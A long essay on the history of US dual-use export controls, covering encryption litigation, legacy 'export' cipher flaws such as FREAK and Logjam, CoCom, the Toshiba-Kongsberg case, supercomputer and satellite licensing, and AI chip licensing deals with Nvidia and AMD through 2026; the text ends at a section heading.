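Three Americans sued over the right to publish encryption code. Philip Karn, the engineer whom the State Department had allowed to export a printed book but not a disk with the same code, lost in a federal court in Washington in March 1996. The judge held that, by law, courts could not review the department's classification of the disk. He also rejected Karn's free-speech claim, reasoning that the government was restricting what the code could do, not the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, and Karn never won a ruling that they were unlawful.

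Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written a short encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the controls on source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that cryptographers used source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, because they could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. The 90-day deadline for decisions no longer applied once an application went to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

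The majority expressed no opinion about object code, the form in which companies usually sell software. According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the ruling. The government changed the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

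Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security could still justify regulating it. The court did not strike down any controls and returned the case to the lower court to consider the new rules.

*Bernstein* may well have influenced the January 2000 rule, but *Junger* came too late to do so. The administration announced its change of policy four months after the *Bernstein* appeal ruling and then treated published source code especially leniently, which weakened the case against the controls before the larger panel of judges could hear it. But the lawsuit cannot explain why the administration also freed finished commercial products, and the exemptions for banks and merchants came before the appeal ruling.

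The *Bernstein* majority's complaints apply beyond encryption, because American export licensing still relies on broad security standards and excludes ordinary judicial review. But a company can use the majority's argument only if the thing that needs a licence counts as speech.

### Lobbying and electronic commerce

Commercial pressure best fits the timing and content of the changes. In 1996 encryption was still largely a specialist purchase. By 1998 banks and shops needed it to take payments over the internet, so weak encryption exposed ordinary transactions to criminals. Banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants had the clearest need, and they received exemptions before the general public did.

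The companies had support in Congress. The Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act would have removed most controls on widely available products. By 1999 more than half of the House had sponsored the bill, and five committees had approved versions of it, though the armed services and intelligence committees rewrote theirs to keep strong controls. In the Senate, John McCain had backed a bill to promote key recovery in 1997, but in 1999 he sponsored one that would have lifted controls on 64-bit encryption products immediately and on 128-bit products by 2002.

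Neither bill became law. The administration's own rule freed 128-bit products two years sooner than McCain had proposed, and officials could still change its terms, whereas a statute would have been harder to reverse. The administration also asked for $80 million over four years for an FBI technical centre, which would give the police another way to deal with encrypted evidence. These steps look like an attempt to reach a settlement with the industry before Congress imposed one.

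Large firms had good access. The Bureau of Export Administration described an "intensive dialogue" with industry that began in March 1998. Its advisory committee on encryption had nearly 40 members, including exporters and manufacturers alongside privacy groups and law enforcement officials. When the bureau invited comments on the January 2000 rule, IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard and Citigroup were among those that responded.

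This was a weaker case of capture than the bargains of the early 1990s. The companies won published terms that their competitors could also use, and the public gained better security. But the exemption for subsidiaries favoured American multinationals at first, because a foreign company had to apply for equivalent treatment. The 2000 rule removed most of that advantage.

In its 2000 report, the bureau still warned that terrorists, drug smugglers and hostile governments could use encryption to hide their communications. Officials lifted most of the controls because the drawbacks of restricting everyone else had grown.

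### What remained in the rules

Exporters still had to submit many products for review, report some sales and avoid embargoed destinations. They also needed a licence to sell more specialised products to many governments. *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*, a lawyer's article on FindLaw, criticised the 2000 rules for giving long and convoluted definitions to familiar terms such as "publicly available". It predicted that few business people would have the patience to work through them without help.

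The reviews gave the government technical details of companies' products even without blocking sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) eased the burden by letting companies that registered with the bureau classify many of their own products and report them once a year. License Exception ENC has lasted much longer than the restrictions it replaced, probably because most companies can comply with it and still sell their products.

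### What remained in the software

The old limits also remained in software, where they caused security problems 15 years after officials had relaxed them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on which encryption methods to use. In the 1990s engineers added weak "export" methods to the standard for these connections so that exported browsers could connect to American servers. Many of these methods used 512-bit public keys to set up the connection. Such keys are much weaker than their length suggests, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possible key.

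Modern browsers no longer requested the export methods, but many servers still accepted them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited this. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, altered the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which some browsers accepted because of a programming error, even though they had not requested it. The attacker could break such a key for about $100 in rented computing time and then read or change the traffic. Many servers reused the same key for long periods, so the attacker could often break it in advance.

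When the researchers announced FREAK, about 37% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable, as were about 26% of all servers offering secure connections. The NSA's website was also vulnerable. An attack also required a vulnerable browser, such as Apple's Safari or the browser on many Android phones.

Two months later David Adrian and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It worked against Diffie-Hellman, another method by which two computers agree on a secret key. This time the weakness was in the standard itself, which gave the browser no reliable way to tell that the server was using an export method. The attack initially affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break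 an individual connection in about a minute.

These percentages measure how many servers were vulnerable, not how many people were attacked. Software makers are also partly to blame, because they could have removed the export methods at any time after 2000. They had little reason to, since the old code did no visible harm and removing it might have cut off a few old browsers. A government that makes companies weaken a product should therefore expect some of the weakness to outlast the rule.

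### Failure or delay

On one reading, the controls failed because people can copy software almost for free. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe similarly called the controls futile because buyers could easily find strong products overseas. The spread of PGP and the 1999 survey support this view.

On the other reading, the controls kept strong encryption out of ordinary products for about a decade, which was much of their purpose. Intelligence officials had hoped only for delay. On this view, a few thousand foreign users of PGP mattered much less than the millions who used whatever encryption came with their computers.

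Strong encryption spread slowly after most controls were lifted in January 2000, which suggests that the controls had not been the main obstacle. Browsers were an exception, because Microsoft and Netscape could now offer 128-bit versions worldwide. But most websites and email services still did not encrypt by default. Google did not make encrypted connections the default for Gmail until 2010, and by Mozilla's count, encrypted pages did not reach half of those that Firefox users loaded until about the start of 2017. Obstacles unrelated to export law slowed adoption: certificates cost money, encryption made extra work for servers, and few users demanded it.

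The controls greatly weakened the encryption people used, but their effect on whether people used encryption at all is less certain. They probably delayed strong encryption in exported mass-market products by several years. A delay of a full decade is harder to defend, since fewer than eight years separated the 40-bit arrangement of 1992 from the January 2000 rule. Supporting the longer figure would require evidence that decisions made under the controls also kept encryption out of later products. The best evidence would be design records from the 1990s showing that companies left encryption out because of export rules rather than cost or weak demand. The National Research Council found some such cases but could not say how common they were.

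## Machine tools, computers and satellites, 1981 to 2014: three other dual-use records

Encryption was unusually hard to control because many people could write it and anyone could copy it. Machine tools, supercomputers and satellites are physical goods, and in the 1980s only a few companies made the best ones. The United States and its allies therefore had a better chance of keeping them from the Soviet Union, and later from China. But several of those companies were Japanese or European, so American officials depended on other governments to license and police them.

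### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

For most of the Cold War the allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By the mid-1980s it had 15 members, including Japan and most of NATO. The members kept confidential lists of nuclear, military and dual-use goods. A member government that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to a communist country had to request an exception, and any other member could block it.

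CoCom had little power to enforce its decisions. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, explains that the committee was not based on a treaty and could not penalise a member. Each member government issued its own licences, inspected its own shipments and prosecuted its own offenders. The committee had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

Governments could easily get round CoCom, as a case from 1976 shows. Cyril Bath, an American company, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. US officials refused, then changed their minds because similar presses were available from France. CoCom still blocked the sale, because the French had exported their presses without asking the committee and would not admit it. Cyril Bath therefore lost the order, while the Soviet Union got French presses.

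The members also had different amounts at stake. Trade with the communist bloc accounted for 1.7% of American exports, but 2% to 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States usually wanted a longer list than its allies did.

CoCom ended in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to target. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, treats the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology after the bloc collapsed as evidence of CoCom's effect. That evidence is weak by itself, since central planning would have held Soviet industry back anyway.

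The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, and Russia, once a main target of the controls, joined it. Its members agreed limits on encryption in 1998. The arrangement still maintains common lists, but each member decides its own licences and none can veto another's sale. When a member refuses a licence for one of the most sensitive items, it tells the others within 60 days. Another member can still sell the same item to the same buyer.

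### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In 1980 a Soviet trading organisation called Tekmashimport began looking for machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring in the US Navy had revealed that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their noise. Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba.

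Toshiba Machine agreed in 1981 to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Each machine could control movement along nine axes at once, which helped it cut the complex curves of a propeller blade. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

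CoCom's rules barred sales of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity company in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials a similar story. Toshiba Machine also sold through its usual export broker, C. Itoh, so that the order would not look suspicious.

No official noticed that the machines differed from the paperwork. Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules and Norway had six licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Japanese and Norwegian engineers went to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four smaller machines for making propellers for $10.7 million, this time describing them as drilling machines.

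Officials gave two accounts of how the allies found out. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow demanded money to keep quiet and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when he did not get it. Pentagon officials said they worked it out from a series of clues. Either way, the allies learned of the first sale about four years after the contracts, and the public learned of it only in April 1987, from a Detroit newspaper.

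The Christian Science Monitor reported that two law firms Toshiba hired to investigate had concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management knowingly authorised the sales. Wrubel also cites Japanese press reports that trade ministry staff had advised the company on how to evade the rules. If those reports were right, the conduct of ministry staff was part of the problem, along with the false paperwork.

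Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a penalty that King's College London values at more than $100 million. C. Itoh could not sell machine tools there for three months, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that prosecutors could not charge them over the machines themselves because a three-year time limit had expired before police made the arrests. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

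Estimates of the damage range from $1 billion to $100 billion. A Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to regain its advantage. Toshiba replied that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the same purpose (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). The first two machines were not in place until the end of 1983, so they probably do not explain all the quieter submarines Western navies were detecting by the mid-1980s. The high estimates came from officials who wanted stricter controls and larger budgets.

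The machines contained no American technology, so US export law did not cover them. Congress instead threatened to cut off the companies' access to the American market. The Senate voted to ban imports from both groups for two to five years, and some members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. IBM, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and other large companies lobbied against the ban because they depended on Toshiba's products. Apple, for example, had a printer that only Toshiba made. The law Congress passed in 1988 was milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but the parent companies lost only their federal contracts.

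The threat still had an effect. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and planned to more than double the number of inspectors. Norway proposed to extend its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. For several years before that, one company had got around a control that 15 governments supported, because officials in one country had accepted its description of a machine.

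### Computers and the moving threshold

Governments wanted to control fast computers because these machines can simulate nuclear explosions and help design weapons. In the 1980s the United States and Japan made nearly all of them, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. When the United States relaxed its limit in 1993 without Japan's agreement, Japan protested and relaxed its own limit by less.

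US rules defined a fast computer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from the machine's design rather than timed on a real task. From 1996 the rules divided countries into four tiers. Allies in the first tier needed no licence, while sales to fourth-tier countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically impossible. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

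The table gives the speed above which a civilian buyer in one of those countries needed a licence. The first two limits predate the tiers. Military buyers faced lower limits from 1996 until August 2000.

| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
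| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Most of the later increase came between July 1999 and January 2002, when the limit rose 27-fold, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, while processors became perhaps three or four times faster. The rest of the increase reflected a change in what counted as an ordinary computer, as manufacturers began putting many processors into one standard machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson link the final increase to Intel's new Itanium chip. A popular type of server with 32 of these chips scored 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. Officials had apparently set the limit with a particular product in mind, although it applied to every exporter.

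Companies argued that if they could not make a sale, a foreign competitor would. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found little support for this in the 1990s. Its 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, reported that American manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in third-tier countries. Those countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else either.

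Clusters were a much bigger problem. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers connected by a network, with software that divides a large calculation among them. Each computer can be slow enough to export without a licence. GAO, which called the control system "ineffective", reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from easily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. An Indian computing centre advertised its own cluster design despite being on the Entity List of restricted buyers.

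A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand and move data between machines themselves. Tasks that required processors to exchange data constantly also ran slowly over an ordinary network. And whatever computer it used, a country needed data from real nuclear tests to simulate a weapon well. So the controls may still have caused some inconvenience after 2000, but they could no longer keep a determined government below a particular computing speed.

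Enforcement was also weak for complete machines. Russia acquired 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed its hydrogen bomb, after the United States had refused to license such sales. Getting them moved to a commercial centre in the same town took two years of negotiation. In 1997 investigators found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute, which had bought it through a distributor in Hong Kong. China returned the computer. A 1997 law required American officials to check on computers after delivery to third-tier countries. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some of them for machines so old that they no longer needed a licence.

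The same law required the President to justify each increase to Congress and then wait six months before changing the level at which exporters had to notify the government of a sale. GAO found the justifications poor. The reports in 2000 covered which computers foreign buyers could get, but included little on what buyers could do with them or how that would affect American security. After the increase to 190,000, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again criticised the government for concentrating on availability. This criticism is consistent with GAO's view that the controls did not work, because officials could have been right to give up on a limit and still have failed to work out how doing so would affect security.

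In January 2003 the United States removed most licence requirements for general-purpose processors, though sales for military use in China and Russia still needed permission. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with another measure of computing speed, following a Wassenaar decision. The new measure better reflected scientific calculations but still applied to one machine at a time.

### Satellites and the waivers

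In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-made satellites on Chinese rockets. After the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned such exports but let the President waive the ban in the national interest. George H. W. Bush issued three waivers and Bill Clinton issued ten between December 1989 and February 1998, covering 20 satellite projects in all. *China*, a chronology for Congress (Kan 2003), lists the satellite, customer and manufacturer for each.

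This was licensing by named project, and it mostly benefited Hughes, Loral and Lockheed Martin, which, together with firms they later bought, built most of the satellites. Their executives had good reason to cultivate the White House. The administration had sanctioned Chinese aerospace firms because China had transferred missile-related equipment, though not complete missiles, to Pakistan. The head of Hughes lobbied against these sanctions in 1993 and 1994. President Clinton issued a new launch waiver in July 1994, while the sanctions were still in force, and lifted them that November.

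The launches carried a risk because China's Long March rockets and its long-range missiles had many parts in common. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) compared the two across 11 kinds of technology and found that six were the same, including engines and propellants, and four were similar. Only the warhead was unique to missiles. American companies could therefore help China's missile programme by explaining why a rocket had failed, without handing over any parts.

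In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded with a Hughes satellite on board. Hughes investigated with Chinese engineers and gave them its findings. One official at the Commerce Department approved the release of Hughes's report without consulting the Defense or State Departments. The Pentagon later concluded that Hughes had shown the Chinese how to correct serious errors in calculating the forces on a rocket and its nose cone during flight.

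Another Long March destroyed a Loral satellite in February 1996. Chinese engineers blamed a faulty solder joint in the guidance system, and insurers wanted somebody outside China to confirm it. Loral led a committee of satellite companies, which met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing and sent them its report before consulting the State Department. Loral said that it had then told the government what had happened, and that the Chinese had learned nothing significant.

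Officials disagreed about the harm. A classified Pentagon study in 1997 found that the two companies had significantly improved Chinese missile guidance, while the CIA saw no proliferation concern at the time. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought Chinese missiles had improved "only incrementally". China reported no failed launches for years after October 1996. American advice may have helped, but Chinese engineers had also found and fixed faults themselves. The most plausible harm was that China learned how American engineers diagnose failures and could apply those methods to future missiles.

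The companies settled civil charges with the State Department. Lockheed Martin settled for $13 million in 2000 in a separate case involving a rocket motor, Loral for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, for $32 million in 2003. The totals included money the companies spent on their own compliance. Loral did not admit wrongdoing, and the Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes.

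### The donation controversy

In February 1998, while prosecutors were still investigating Loral, President Clinton signed a waiver for another of its satellites. His national security adviser had told him that the Justice Department thought a waiver could seriously damage any prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. When The New York Times reported the investigation in April, many Republicans suspected that Loral had bought the waiver.

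Investigators found no evidence for that. The head of the Justice Department's campaign finance task force, Charles LaBella, wrote that the allegations against Schwartz probably did not merit an investigation. He still recommended an independent prosecutor because the allegations involved the President, but the Attorney General refused. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports*, released in May 1999, dealt separately with missile technology and Chinese attempts to influence American politics. According to Kan, the committee found no link between the two.

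Even so, the waiver system made suspicion almost inevitable, and even a proper decision could be hard to defend. The President had to approve a particular company's project under a test as vague as "the national interest", and the company's chairman was free to give money to the President's party.

### The munitions rule and its costs

Congress responded by taking away much of the executive branch's discretion. Commerce had taken over most satellite licensing from State in 1996, and a 1998 law moved it back on 15 March 1999. The law put all satellites, including ordinary television satellites, and their parts on the US Munitions List and barred the President from removing them. No statute treated any other dual-use product this way. The President could still waive the Tiananmen ban for a satellite project, but now had to give Congress a detailed justification.

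The rule worked against Chinese launches at first because every foreign commercial satellite contained American parts and so needed American permission. Foreign manufacturers then began building satellites without those parts. Connectivity Business' *US government report recommends satellite export changes* describes how Thales Alenia Space, a European company, sold satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the American munitions rules. Western satellite operators could launch these on Chinese rockets, which were often cheaper.

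American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market fell from roughly four-fifths before 1999 to about half by the mid-2000s, though estimates vary with the method. The industry blamed the munitions rule, which probably explains part of the fall, especially in sales to customers who wanted a Chinese launch, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from other causes. American firms had built large fleets of satellites for the phone companies Iridium and Globalstar in the late 1990s, and both soon went bankrupt. European manufacturers were also improving. And since the world orders only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, a handful of contracts can shift the shares considerably.

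The government eventually accepted much of the industry's argument. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that the rule did little for security, because buyers could get equivalent satellites elsewhere. It also warned that when foreign companies stopped buying American parts, the United States learned less about what other countries were building. The monitoring rules oddly required the government to ensure that someone guarded a custom-made table for mounting a satellite in Russia, but not to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a rocket engine.

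In January 2013 President Obama signed a law that let the government take satellites off the munitions list, and in 2014 new rules moved most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department's list. Military satellites and the most powerful imaging satellites stayed on the munitions list. The ban on exports to China also remained, which the 2012 report had recommended even for ordinary communications satellites, according to LexBlog.

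### Galileo

A country may also build a substitute for a technology it can already use. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose signals anyone can use for free. Until May 2000 the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and even after that it could jam the signal in a particular region during a war. European governments worried about relying on a foreign military's system for aviation, shipping and their own armed forces.

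The European Commission proposed a civilian satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 1999. The Pentagon objected in 2001 that its signals might interfere with military GPS, but European ministers approved the funding in March 2002. The two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004, and Galileo began its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after the proposal.

European governments feared losing GPS, but they also wanted contracts for their aerospace companies and a share of a growing market. The fear helped justify paying billions of euros for a service that Europe was already getting for free. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that relying on foreign AI models carries a similar risk, because the country that produces them can withdraw access within days.

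### Which controls lasted

CoCom lasted 44 years, longer than any of the other arrangements, because its members had a common enemy and made most of the advanced goods that the Soviet Union wanted. Individual governments cheated or were careless, but none had much reason to abandon the system until the Cold War ended. Wassenaar has also lasted, at least partly because it requires so little of its members.

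The ban on launching American satellites in China has lasted for different reasons. There are few manufacturers, the American parts are hard to replace, and nobody can launch a satellite secretly, so a customer who broke the rules would soon be caught. The milling machines were just as conspicuous, but they went to a Soviet shipyard that no Western inspector could enter, so their size made violations easier to detect only before they left Japan.

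Computers did not have any of these advantages for long. Few companies made the fastest machines, but many sold processors and network equipment that could replace them. Officials had to keep raising the limit or restrict products that were already on office desks. Advanced AI chips, like satellites, have few suppliers, but buyers can combine large numbers of weaker chips instead.

A control can also last because it is hard to end. The munitions rule for satellites survived for 15 years mainly because Congress had written it into law, and it stayed in force long after foreign companies had learned to avoid it. The waivers were much more flexible, but by 1998 they had created distrust that led Congress to add the munitions rule on top of them.

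## Chip licences as bargains with named firms, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List. American companies now needed licences to supply one of their largest customers, and officials decided firm by firm who got them, much as presidents had done with satellite launches. From 2022 the government handled AI chips similarly. It wrote privately to Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that designed most of the advanced AI chips on the open market, and by 2025 it wanted a share of their revenue.

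### Licences to supply Huawei

Despite its usual presumption of denial, BIS made large exceptions for Huawei. Microsoft received a licence for mass-market software in November 2019. In 2020 BIS extended the control to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, which cut Huawei off from its main manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It also licensed two American firms to sell Huawei finished chips, Intel for laptop processors and Qualcomm for 4G phone chips but not the newer 5G ones.

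Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences for up to $61 billion in sales to Huawei, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. Companies often sell much less than a licence allows.

AMD, Intel's main rival in laptop processors, applied for a similar licence in early 2021. Reuters reported in March 2024, long after the 90-day limit, that AMD had never received an answer. The share of Huawei's laptops with AMD processors fell from about 47% in 2020 to about 9% in the first half of 2023, and Intel took nearly all the rest. An AMD presentation seen by Reuters put the gap between the two firms' sales at $512 million by early 2023. By leaving AMD's application unanswered, officials gave Intel most of Huawei's laptop processor business, though nobody has shown that they meant to favour Intel.

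Intel lost its advantage in 2024. In April Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republicans in Congress demanded to know why Commerce had allowed it. In May the department revoked licences held by Intel and Qualcomm. Intel told investors that its quarterly revenue would fall below the midpoint of its forecast. Qualcomm had less to lose, because Huawei had gone back to its own phone chips the year before. The processor in the laptop was an ordinary commercial product, so the revocation looks more like a response to the criticism than to a new danger.

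### Thresholds and redesigned chips

On 26 August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. AMD received a similar letter about its MI250. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose $400 million of sales that quarter. Six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS published a general rule with technical limits. This is about the best example of how an is-informed letter can work, because officials closed a gap quickly and then told everyone where the limit was.

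BIS rates a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 4,992. The October 2022 rule covered chips that were rated at 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800.

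BIS took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance relative to the size of the chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose rating of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 was a poor chip for training large models, but it could read its memory faster than the H100. That speed matters when people use a model, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it generates text.

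Nvidia had followed the published rules each time, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Officials also kept imposing licence requirements by letter. A July 2023 letter required licences for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East, according to Nvidia's August quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). The October 2023 rule made a similar requirement public.

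### The H20 letter and its cost

On 9 April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip by letter, and five days later it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Its stated reason was the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement used the H20's performance as a threshold, so it also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

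Nvidia (2025) first told investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion, but the charge that Nvidia (2025) reported in its results for the quarter was $4.5 billion. Nvidia had built or ordered H20s for a single market, and when that market closed it had to write off the stock and orders it could not use elsewhere. The charge did not include lost sales. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion.

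A letter that takes effect immediately is particularly expensive in this industry. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the company sometimes has to order parts more than 12 months ahead and cannot always cancel those orders.

In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences after all. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, met President Trump at the White House on 6 August, and BIS began issuing licences two days later. In return, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20%. AMD agreed to the same share for its equivalent chip, the MI308.

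Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) quotes a BIS official as saying that the licences did not state the payment as a condition either. The arrangement soon mattered little because China discouraged the purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licences in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

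### The H200 terms

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, and that the government would take 25% of the sales. Huang had bargained with him personally. A year later Huang told House members in testimony that Trump had started at 50% and that he himself had suggested 15% before accepting 25%, according to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026).

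This time the government published most of the terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a processing rating below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It still presumes denial for faster chips. The H200 is rated at about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X at about 20,900, so officials set a general limit just above a particular product's rating, as they did for computers in 2002.

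The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This requirement was a sensible response to the A800 and the H20, because a company can no longer get the easier review for a chip it designs specifically for China.

Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the count begins with the chip's first commercial sale, so a company that has sold a chip at home for years starts with a high limit.

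Under the remaining conditions, the exporter certifies that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that nobody on the Entity List will use them, even remotely. The buyer needs physical security and procedures for checking its own customers, and the exporter has to identify intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch in the United States. The laboratory can confirm how fast a chip is, but what happens to it in China is harder to verify, and for that BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter.

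Testing also brings the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the United States. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% import duty on chips of this kind, with exemptions for most domestic uses, and the government collects its share through this duty.

### What a percentage is worth

Nvidia's production costs were 28.9% of its revenue in the 2026 fiscal year. If that share is the same for the chips it sells to China, it makes a gross profit of $71.10 on every $100 of those sales. The table shows how much of that profit the government would take at each percentage Huang mentioned, assuming the duty is a share of the final price.

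| Government's share of revenue | Payment per $100 of sales | Gross profit left | Share of gross profit taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $15 | $56.10 | 21% |
| 25% | $25 | $46.10 | 35% |
| 50% | $50 | $21.10 | 70% |

Even at 50% Nvidia would have made money on each chip, which helps explain why Huang did not walk away.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). 25% of that is $600 million, though the true figure may be lower because customs officers value a chip when it enters the country, not when Nvidia sells it on. For the H20, 15% of $60 million is only $9 million.

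A heavy enough duty could in principle reduce how many chips China buys, but Nvidia said in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the duty on to its customers. Chinese buyers therefore pay about what they would have paid anyway, and the chips are just as useful to them. The payment to the Treasury does nothing about the risk that a Chinese military laboratory will use the chips, whereas the Lotus bargain of 1996 served the purpose of encryption controls by giving the NSA access to foreign messages.

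### Whether the government may charge

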